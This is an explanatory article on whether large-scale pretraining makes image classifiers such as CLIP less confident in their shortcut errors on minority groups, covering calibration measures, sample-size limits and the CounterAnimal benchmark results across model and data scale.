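# Large-scale pretraining and confident shortcut errors on minority groups

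## Shortcuts, minority groups and confidence in pretrained image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on many labelled pictures by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This training does not force the network to use the object itself. If nearly every waterbird in the training pictures sits on water, the water predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. Researchers call a feature a spurious attribute if it correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A shortcut error is a wrong prediction that follows the spurious attribute instead of the object, as when a classifier labels a duck in a forest "landbird".

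Many developers now start from a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a very large and general collection of images. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Large pretrained models make fewer mistakes on most tests, but that doesn't establish whether they are also less confident in the shortcut errors they still make.

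### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into positive scores that add up to 1. For class i with logit z_i, the score is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j.

Suppose a network outputs a logit of 3 for "landbird" and 1 for "waterbird". The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the softmax scores are 20.1/22.8 = 0.88 and 2.7/22.8 = 0.12. The network predicts "landbird", and its confidence, the largest softmax score, is 0.88. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 13 and 11 would also give 0.88. A gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of zero gives 0.5, the lowest possible confidence.

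Softmax scores have the form of probabilities, but they may not match how often the network is correct. For example, a network can give each of a thousand answers a confidence of 0.98 and get three hundred of them wrong. An evaluator therefore has to check calibration, the agreement between confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. A confident error is a wrong prediction whose confidence is at or above a stated threshold, such as 0.9.

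### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence on shortcut errors comes from two datasets. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The background is the spurious attribute and shows either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

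CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to decide whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Each combination of label and spurious attribute forms a group, so both datasets have four groups. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), a study of training methods for such datasets, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
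|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
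| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

*Just Train Twice* (2021) lists waterbirds on land and landbirds on water as the two minority groups in Waterbirds. A rule that predicted the label from the background alone would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every image in those two groups. In CelebA, the only minority group is blond men. Men make up under 6% of people with blond hair, while women and men are about equally common among people without it.

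The test sets also differ in how many images they have of each rare group. Sagawa and colleagues composed the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could split each bird type evenly between backgrounds at test time, which leaves hundreds of images for judging each rare group. Researchers can't create more images of blond men for CelebA in the same way. Its test set has 180 of them, so a single mistake changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

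Average accuracy barely reflects errors in groups this small. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and measured 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on the group where the model did worst (worst-group accuracy). On CelebA the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Their Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set, so a 40% error rate among waterbirds on land would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

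Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network with such results can still have learned what a waterbird looks like. Their ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on its worst Waterbirds group, but 93.7% when they replaced every background with plain grey. They also found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the logits for the background alone.

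That sum explains how a shortcut error can be confident. If the bird contributes a gap of 2 in favour of "waterbird" and a forest contributes a gap of 5 in favour of "landbird", the network predicts "landbird" with a gap of 3, or a confidence of 0.95, even though the bird's contribution favours the right answer. Confidence falls towards 0.5 only when the two contributions nearly cancel.

### How CLIP classifies an image

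CLIP learned to match images with text, whereas a conventional classifier learns to choose from a fixed list of classes. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, using 500,000 search terms and keeping at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each of these networks turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input as a direction in a shared space. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

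CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. It computes the similarity between every image and every text in the batch, multiplies the similarities by one learned scale, and uses the results as logits. The training objective rewards a high softmax score for the true text of each image and for the true image of each text. Radford and colleagues started the scale at about 14 (they give its inverse, 0.07) and capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. In the released models, the scale is about 100.

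CLIP can use the same method for zero-shot classification, which requires no training on the task. The user writes a short description of each class, called a prompt, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". CLIP embeds the image and the prompts, multiplies the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt by the scale, and applies softmax. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set.

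The scale strongly affects confidence. Take an image whose cosine similarity is 0.27 to the landbird prompt and 0.24 to the waterbird prompt. At a scale of 100, the logits are 27 and 24, and the confidence is 0.95. The same similarities would give 0.61 at the starting scale of 14 and 0.51 with no scale at all. The answer is "landbird" in all three cases. A background that shifts the similarities by a few hundredths can therefore produce a confident answer, right or wrong. Pretraining set the scale for picking one text out of 32,768 and never adjusted it for choosing between two kinds of bird.

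### Three ways to use a pretrained model

Zero-shot classification uses the pretrained model unchanged. The other two common methods train the model further on labelled images from the task, and both count as fine-tuning in a broad sense. Linear probing freezes the image encoder and trains only a new last layer on its outputs. Full fine-tuning trains the new layer and all the encoder's parameters together.

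Fine-tuning the whole model leads to different errors than training only a new last layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two methods on ten datasets in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). On test images that resembled the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and a new last layer averaged 83%. On images from a different source or in a different style, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and a new last layer 66%. They attribute this to full fine-tuning changing the encoder's features for the kinds of image in the training set while leaving them largely unchanged for other kinds. The last layer is then fitted to the changed features and works less well on unfamiliar images. The ten datasets did not include Waterbirds or CelebA, and the result does not settle which method is better for minority groups.

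Shortcut errors depend on the data that determines how much weight a classifier gives the background. For a new last layer, that data is the task's own images. You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, plotted CLIP's features for Waterbirds images in two dimensions and found that the points separated by background, not by bird type. A two-dimensional plot discards most of what the features contain, though, and they also report that retraining the last layer greatly improves accuracy on the worst group. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, trained only a last layer on CLIP's features, with extra weight on the rare groups, for 29 CelebA attributes that correlate with gender. Worst-group accuracy passed 75% for more than 25 of the attributes. So CLIP's features mostly contain the information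 about the object, but a last layer trained on skewed data without such a correction can still rely on the background.

### Minority groups are relative to a training set

A group is a minority only in relation to a particular training set. Waterbirds on land are a minority in the Waterbirds dataset, which affects any model trained on it but not a zero-shot CLIP model, which learns its correlations from web data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) points out that zero-shot use also has no task-specific stage that could correct those correlations.

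Some of the correlations in Waterbirds also appear in web data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tests OpenAI's CLIP on all four Waterbirds groups. Accuracy on waterbirds was 88.3% with water backgrounds and 70.1% with land backgrounds, while accuracy on landbirds was 99.1% with land backgrounds and 90.5% with water backgrounds. Dai and Joshi provide more direct evidence that the background causes the difference. When they erased the backgrounds, zero-shot accuracy rose on both minority groups and fell on waterbirds on water.

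Captions are a plausible cause of this. In *SAGE*, a paper on choosing better prompts, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that web captions often name the bird but omit the scenery. If most images captioned "a photo of a landbird" show land, the model can learn to associate that phrase with land backgrounds as well as landbirds. Dai and Joshi found this pattern in the text encoder. The prompt "a photo of a camel" matched desert pictures more closely than pasture pictures, although none of the pictures contained a camel.

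OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot count how many examples each group has. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) used CLIP models that other developers had trained on LAION-400M, a public collection built to resemble OpenAI's. For each pair of words they computed the pointwise mutual information, log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))], which is high when two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second item, and asked a CLIP model to name the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the most strongly associated pairs than for the 5% with the weakest. The gap was still 10 points when they used real photographs with a small pasted-in item, which suggests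 that it did not arise only because the image generator drew odd combinations badly. Caption words are only a proxy for what an image shows, but this is the closest available substitute for counting which combinations are rare in CLIP's training data.

Some of CLIP's minority groups do not appear in older benchmarks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, sorted wildlife photographs by background and found that one CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. They kept only animals for which that model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, so the selection guaranteed a gap for that model. CLIP models trained on other data also showed gaps on the same photographs, which is stronger evidence. Networks trained on ImageNet were less affected, but the comparison favours them because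 the photographs were selected using a CLIP model.

### Two hypotheses about scale

Scale here means a larger model, a larger pretraining dataset, or both. Suppose a small model misclassifies 300 of 1,000 waterbirds on land, with an average confidence of 0.9 on those errors, and a large model misclassifies only 100. Scale might lower confidence on minority-group errors, in which case the large model's 100 errors might average 0.65, or it might only make the errors rarer, in which case they would still average about 0.9. Worst-group accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which hypothesis is correct.

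Whether scale makes shortcut errors less confident or only rarer matters when people review only a classifier's low-confidence predictions. If the errors only become rarer, those that remain will go through without review, and they will fall mostly on groups that were rare in the training data.

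## Measuring the number of errors and their confidence separately

To find out whether scale makes shortcut errors less confident or only rarer, an evaluator has to measure two quantities in each group: how often the classifier is wrong, and how confident it is when it is wrong. A simple identity connects them. For a group g and a confidence threshold t, such as 0.9,

P(wrong and confidence ≥ t | g) = P(wrong | g) × P(confidence ≥ t | wrong, g).

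The left side is the rate of confident errors among all images in the group. The right side multiplies the group's error rate by the confident share, which is the share of its errors made with confidence at or above the threshold. The equation is the standard rule for the probability of two events occurring together, so it holds for any classifier, dataset and threshold.

Suppose a classifier gets 30% of waterbirds on land wrong, and half of those errors have a confidence of at least 0.9. Confident errors then make up 15% of the group. A larger model could lower that to 7.5% by halving either the error rate or the share of errors that are confident, while the other stays the same. The two can also move in opposite directions. If the error rate falls to 15% but every remaining error is confident, confident errors still make up 15% of the group.

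The scale of the logits affects the confident share but not the error rate, so comparing two models requires reporting each model's logit scale as well as the threshold.

The confident share can also rise because a larger model corrects the easy errors first. Suppose a small model makes 200 errors, 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and 100 with a confidence of 0.95. A larger model corrects the 100 errors with a confidence of 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged. The average confidence of an error rises from 0.775 to 0.95, although the larger model is no more confident in any wrong answer than the small one. An evaluator with both models' outputs can check for this by comparing the models' confidence on the images that both get wrong.

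### Calibration and expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which P(correct | confidence = p) = p at every p from 0 to 1. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Real test sets rarely contain many images with exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort the predictions into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

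ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Here n is the total number of images, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a test set of 1,000 images is split into two bins. The 600 images in the first have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the 400 in the second have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 75%. Both gaps are 5 points, so the ECE is 0.05. The classifier is overconfident on the first bin and underconfident on the second, but the ECE would be the same if it were overconfident by 5 points on both.

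The signed calibration error shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) calculates it by removing the absolute value from the ECE formula, which makes overconfidence negative. The signed figures below subtract accuracy from confidence instead, so overconfidence is positive. Without the absolute value, the bins no longer affect the result, and the signed error is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, it is 0.85 − 0.84, or 1 percentage point.

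### Calibration within groups

An evaluator can also calculate these measures on the images of one group. A signed error of zero in a group means that the classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy there, but the two can still differ at particular confidence levels. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on half of a group and 0.6 on the other half, and gets 75% of each half right. Its signed error is zero, but it is overconfident by 15 points on the answers that would pass a threshold of 0.9.

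Multicalibration is a stricter condition that rules this out. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a standard of fairness. It requires predictions to be calibrated on every set in a chosen collection, and the sets may overlap. Their definition concerns the predicted probability of an event, such as a borrower repaying a loan. It also covers a classifier's confidence if the event is "this answer is correct", which is how Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to the answers of language models. For image groups, the condition is

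P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p for every confidence level p and every group g.

Multicalibration limits the rate of confident errors. If a classifier is exactly multicalibrated, then in any group at most 10% of its answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more can be wrong, so confident errors can't exceed 10% of the group.

Real classifiers meet the condition only approximately, and some definitions allow small groups a much larger error. Detommaso and colleagues divide the permitted squared error by the group's share of the data. With a constant of 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the images may have a mean squared calibration error of 0.2, equivalent to a gap of about 45 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, avoid this by reporting the calibration error of the worst group,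 whatever its size.

### Two models with an ECE of zero

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident on a minority group. For example, suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 500 of them from a minority group. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. It is right on 97% of the majority and 57% of the minority, or 9,215 + 285 = 9,500 images. All its predictions fall into a single bin where confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so its ECE is zero. Model B is larger and gives every answer a confidence of 0.97. It is right on 98% of the majority and 78% of the minority, or 9,700 images in all, so its ECE is also zero.

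| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of every answer | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 97% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Signed error on the majority | −2 points | −1 point |
| Signed error on the minority | +38 points | +19 points |
| Minority errors | 215 | 110 |
| Minority errors with confidence ≥ 0.9 | 215 | 110 |
| Minority errors with confidence ≥ 0.96 | 0 | 110 |

This example is constructed, and real classifiers don't give every answer the same confidence. The uniform confidence just makes the arithmetic easy to check.

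Model B makes about half as many minority errors as Model A, but it is more confident in each of them. Its overconfidence on the minority, measured as the signed error (average confidence minus accuracy), is still lower, at 19 points compared with 38, because its accuracy is 21 points higher and its confidence only 2 points higher. So a smaller calibration gap in a minority group doesn't show that a model is less confident in its remaining errors.

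Whether the rate of confident errors in the minority group rises or falls also depends on the confidence threshold. The rate falls from 43% to 22% at a threshold of 0.9, but rises from zero to 22% at 0.96.

The ECE is zero for both models because the formula pools all the images in a bin before it takes the absolute value. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pooled gap in a bin is the average of the groups' gaps, weighted by their sizes. For Model A that is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 38 = 0. Splitting the predictions into more bins wouldn't necessarily help, since the groups' gaps can cancel in each one.

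The smaller a group is, the less underconfidence on other images is needed to cancel its overconfidence. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men among 19,962 images. If a classifier were overconfident by 38 points on them, underconfidence of about 0.35 points on the other images would make the overall signed error zero. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land make up 5% of the training set but half of the test set. Overconfidence on them therefore has a large effect on ECE, unless the evaluator reweights the test images to match the training set.

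Lin and colleagues measured this kind of cancellation in a language-model agent, a program that answers a question in several steps. At each step, the agent stated how likely it was to succeed. Its stated confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which only 15 of 300 runs reached. The average gap over every step of every run, calculated from their figures, is 1.3 points. Recalibrating on all the steps together widened the gap at the sixth step to 41 points.

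### What calibration within a group leaves open

Even a multicalibrated classifier can be confident in all its errors. If it has a confidence of 0.97 on every image in a group and gets 97% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated on that group, but all its errors there have a confidence of 0.97. Because calibration depends on how many confident answers are wrong, an evaluator who wants to know whether the remaining shortcut errors are confident needs to measure separately how many of them have high confidence.

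Calibration on the errors alone is not a useful goal, since Hansen and colleagues note that an imperfect model will always fail it. Accuracy on the misclassified images is zero by definition, while confidence is at least 0.5 when there are two classes.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be overconfident on a group such as waterbirds on land, because the group is defined partly by the label, which the classifier doesn't know. Suppose 100 photographs taken on land are too blurred to show the kind of bird, and 90 of the birds are landbirds. The best possible classifier would label all 100 "landbird" with a confidence of 0.9. It would be perfectly calibrated on the full set but overconfident by 90 percentage points on the 10 waterbirds, all of which it gets wrong.

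Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same argument with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city, and it rains on eight of them. In another city, the forecast is 20% on each of ten days, and it rains on two. The forecasts are well calibrated in both cities, but on the days that turned out sunny, the forecast chance of rain was 80% in the first city and only 20% in the second. The researchers conclude that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that can't be identified until the outcome is known.

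Some overconfidence in a minority group may therefore be unavoidable when the images are ambiguous. Ambiguity probably explains little of the overconfidence on Waterbirds, because the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues tested did far better on its worst group when the backgrounds were grey.

### What a study needs to report

To show whether scale changes the number of minority-group errors, their confidence or both, a study needs to report the following for each model:

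- the error rate in each group, and the training set in which the group is a minority
- the distribution of confidence on the group's errors, for example the share at or above 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, since an average can hide a cluster of very confident errors
- calibration within the group, including whether the model is over- or underconfident
- the sample size behind each figure, which is the number of images for the error rate and calibration, but only the number of errors for the confidence of errors

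Anyone who plans to withhold low-confidence answers also needs the confidence of the correct answers, because a threshold withholds some of those as well.

### How few errors remain in a small group

The more accurate a model is, the fewer errors there are for estimating what share of them are confident. The table below shows the number of errors for two small test groups at several levels of accuracy. It also gives approximate 95% margins for the confident share, assuming that half of the errors are confident.

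| Accuracy in the group | Waterbirds on land (642 images) | Blond men in CelebA (180 images) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 193 errors, ±7 points | 54 errors, ±13 points |
| 90% | 64 errors, ±12 points | 18 errors, ±23 points |
| 95% | 32 errors, ±17 points | 9 errors, ±33 points |
| 98% | 13 errors, ±27 points | 4 errors, ±49 points |

The formula behind these margins is unreliable below about ten errors, but the confident share is clearly imprecise when there are so few. With four errors, the share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a single photograph can change it by 25 points. Comparisons between models are also imprecise. If a small model makes 193 errors on waterbirds on land and half are confident, while a larger one makes 32 and three quarters are confident, the difference of 25 points has a margin of about 17 points.

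Small groups also tend to inflate ECE. Suppose a bin holds 25 images with a confidence of 0.8 and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. It should get 20 right, but chance will often make that 18 or 22, a gap of 8 points. ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error, so these chance gaps add up. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier on samples of 200 images and still measured large calibration errors. In another simulation, samples of under 500 images reliably revealed miscalibration only when it exceeded 10%, and detecting miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 images.

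This bias can make groups appear to differ in calibration when they don't. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared a test set of images of light-skinned people with a smaller sample drawn from the same set. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the two, and the differences disappeared when the sample sizes were equal. For the same reason, *meval* (2025), a paper on software for evaluating models, describes ECE as ill-suited to comparing subgroups.

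Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias in ECE grows as a model's true calibration improves. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the ECE of badly calibrated language models on random subsets of 771 sentences that test for gender bias, and the average fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500. If a larger model is better calibrated on a minority group, ECE may therefore understate the improvement.

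Taking the worst of many groups inflates the measured expected calibration error (ECE) further, as Lin and colleagues note. Hansen and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.022 overall and 0.106 on the worst group for a small neural network trained on a survey of medical spending. Some of that gap may come from the small size of the groups.

To estimate ECE better, Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of images and an estimator that corrects for the bias. For a small group, though, the signed error is often safer, because it needs no bins and sampling noise doesn't bias it. With 180 images and an accuracy of 57%, its margin of error is about 7 points, small enough to establish overconfidence of 38 points.

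*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) suggests reporting the size of a calibration error separately from the evidence for it. The evidence is measured by dividing the error by the variation that chance alone would produce in a calibrated model. An error of 0.05 is well established if it is 20 times this variation, but it could be due to sampling chance if it is only twice the variation.

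None of these methods increases the number of errors available from a group that has only a few. Training the same model several times produces more wrong answers, but they are on the same photographs, so they are not independent evidence. The other minority group in the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on water, has more test photographs (2,255), so even a model that classified 98% of them correctly would make about 45 errors.

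## Counting background errors in zero-shot models of different sizes

Whether larger zero-shot models make fewer background errors depends partly on how researchers chose the test images. Many robustness tests are variants of ImageNet that researchers usually built around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues argue that these tests overstate CLIP's robustness, because CLIP tends to fail on different images.

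### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues sorted wildlife photographs by background to make a test set called CounterAnimal. They took animal names from ImageNet's list of classes and downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand, using labels such as snow, grass, water and sky.

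They then classified the photographs with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches. The letter after it gives the model's size (B, L, H, G and bigG, from small to large), and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. They kept only animals with an accuracy gap above 5% between the two groups, which left 45 classes with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. Averaged over these animals, the same model classified 67.1% of the easy photographs and 37.0% of the hard ones correctly.

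If these are shortcut errors, the hard backgrounds should be rare in CLIP's training data. To check, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same source as LAION-400M, for the 100 images that best matched each animal's name, and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. For example, they found 30 ostriches on the ground and none in water. Arctic foxes were an exception, appearing 26 times on grass (the hard background) and 23 times on snow. The background labels are also imprecise. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the photographs, merges some labels because terms such as grass, green and forest overlap in meaning.

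### The effect of the selecting model

On CounterAnimal, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points of accuracy between the easy and hard photographs, while a CLIP model with the same architecture lost 20.0. Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model and called the result CounterAnimal-I.

| Model | Training data | Drop on CounterAnimal (points) | Drop on CounterAnimal-I (points) |
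|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selected CounterAnimal) | LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

On CounterAnimal-I, the CLIP version of ViT-B/16 had the smaller drop. Each model used to select backgrounds also had a drop 10 to 12 points larger on the test set it was used to build than on the other test set. Some of this difference reflects correlations specific to the model's training data, and some is probably chance, since choosing the backgrounds with the largest observed gap also selects for random variation.

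The prompt's wording also contributes to the drop. When Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 prompts instead of using the single prompt from the selection step, the drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the CLIP model used to select CounterAnimal's images. CounterAnimal therefore can't establish whether CLIP or ImageNet training is more robust in general, and is better suited to comparing CLIP models with one another.

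### Model size

The cleanest comparison of model sizes uses five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion image-text pairs. The error rates and ratios below are calculated from the accuracies Wang and colleagues report for CounterAnimal.

| Model | Error on easy photographs | Error on hard photographs | Difference (points) | Hard error ÷ easy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 46.8% | 20.0 | 1.75 |
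| ViT-L/14 | 17.8% | 33.7% | 16.0 | 1.90 |
| ViT-H/14 | 14.3% | 26.9% | 12.6 | 1.88 |
| ViT-G/14 | 13.2% | 26.7% | 13.5 | 2.02 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 12.4% | 23.0% | 10.6 | 1.85 |

The largest CLIP model makes about half as many errors as the smallest on both hard and easy photographs, which also halves the difference between the two error rates. Wang and colleagues conclude from this smaller difference that larger CLIP models are more robust to spurious features, but an error is still nearly twice as likely on a hard photograph as on an easy one.

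The difference can also be small because a model does badly everywhere. MiniGPT-4, a chat model built on a CLIP encoder, had a difference of only 8.3 points, but it was wrong on 52% of the easy photographs.

Other ways of comparing the two groups give slightly different results. The odds of an error (errors divided by correct answers) were 2.4 times as high on hard photographs for ViT-B/16 and 2.1 times for ViT-bigG/14, a modest improvement. If every photograph counts equally, instead of every animal, the ratio of error rates rises from 1.95 to 2.30. By all of these measures, the larger model still appears far from free of the background effect.

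Using a small CLIP model to select the hard photographs may also exaggerate the benefit of size, because its errors probably resemble those of other small CLIP models more than those of large ones. On CounterAnimal-I, the difference shrinks only from 16.5 points for ViT-B/16 to 12.4 for ViT-bigG/14, and the ratio rises from 1.53 to 1.91.

These models differ in more than size. ViT-B/16 uses slightly larger patches than the others, and the bigger models generally have bigger text encoders. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that a bigger text encoder is not always an advantage.

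Averages over 45 animals also hide cases in which a larger model did worse. Among models trained on LAION-400M, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raised accuracy on polar bears on grass from 79% to 91%. For garter snakes, the same change raised accuracy on grass (the easy background) from 62% to 86% but lowered accuracy on bare earth from 22% to 18%.

### Data size and curation

The same calculation for a single architecture, ViT-L/14, separates the effect of the training data from that of model size.

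| Training data | Error on easy photographs | Error on hard photographs | Hard error ÷ easy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 19.1% | 36.7% | 1.92 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 14.6% | 29.7% | 2.03 |
| LAION-2B | 17.8% | 33.7% | 1.90 |
| DataComp-1B | 10.7% | 20.1% | 1.88 |
| DFN-2B | 9.2% | 19.5% | 2.11 |

Using about five times as much LAION data lowered the error on hard photographs by only 3 points, and OpenAI's much smaller collection gave better results than LAION-2B. Curation had a far larger effect. DataComp-1B was filtered with an existing CLIP model to remove pairs whose captions matched the images poorly, and DFN-2B was filtered with a separate network trained to select good pairs. ViT-L/14 models trained on either collection made fewer errors on hard photographs than the much larger ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B.

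Curation, like increased model size, lowered the error rates on easy and hard photographs by similar proportions, so the rate on hard photographs stayed close to twice the rate on easy ones. Well-matched captions seem to help a model recognise animals in general, including against unusual backgrounds.

### Why contrastive training can favour the background

Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified version of CLIP, that the training objective does not prevent the model from learning spurious features. Each image has two features, an animal and a background, and its caption carries information about both. Training rewards similarity between an image and its own caption, so the model gives weight to any feature that varies together in images and captions. If the background nearly always matches the animal, the model gives weight to both.

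Let the animal feature have an average strength of 1 and a variance of σ². Let the background have strength μ and match the animal with probability p in the training data. On an image with the wrong background, the animal contributes 1 + σ² on average towards the correct class, and the background contributes 2μp − 1 towards the wrong one.

With σ² = 1, μ = 2 and p close to 1, the contributions are 2 and 3, so the background usually determines the prediction. If the background feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model gets about 66% of the mismatched images wrong and about 98% of the matching ones right.

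The proof shows that when the background is a strong and consistent signal, the error rate on mismatched images is at least about one half. Adding any amount of data with the same correlation doesn't lower this bound. But the proof uses linear encoders, so it can't be used to predict what happens as a real network grows. Real CLIP models also do much better than this, and the largest in the comparison above is right on 77% of the hard photographs.

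Wang and colleagues tested whether more descriptive captions would help a model learn the object and the scenery separately by fine-tuning CLIP on pictures in which the background colour usually matched the object. On new combinations of object and colour, a ViT-B/16 scored 21.0% after training with captions that named only the object and 1.7% when the captions also named the colour.

### How many of the errors come from the background

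A higher error rate on hard photographs doesn't prove that the background caused the extra errors, because the animals might also be further away, partly hidden or in unusual poses. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tries to identify the cause of each error with a heat map of the image regions that support the model's answer.

The method groups image patches with similar embeddings into clusters, then blocks one cluster at a time from influencing the model's summary of the image. It records how far the similarity between the image and the predicted class falls, and the heat map shows clusters that cause a larger fall as more important. A separate segmentation program outlines the foreground objects. If the heat map for a misclassified image overlaps more with the background than with the foreground, the mistake counts as a background error. GPT-4o classifies the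 remaining errors by whether the correct and predicted classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do, based on the class names.

A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of its hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attributed 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of the errors on hard ones to the background. They attributed 60.4% of all errors to confusion between similar-looking classes. Because the two background percentages are so close, they question whether CounterAnimal mainly measures reliance on the background.

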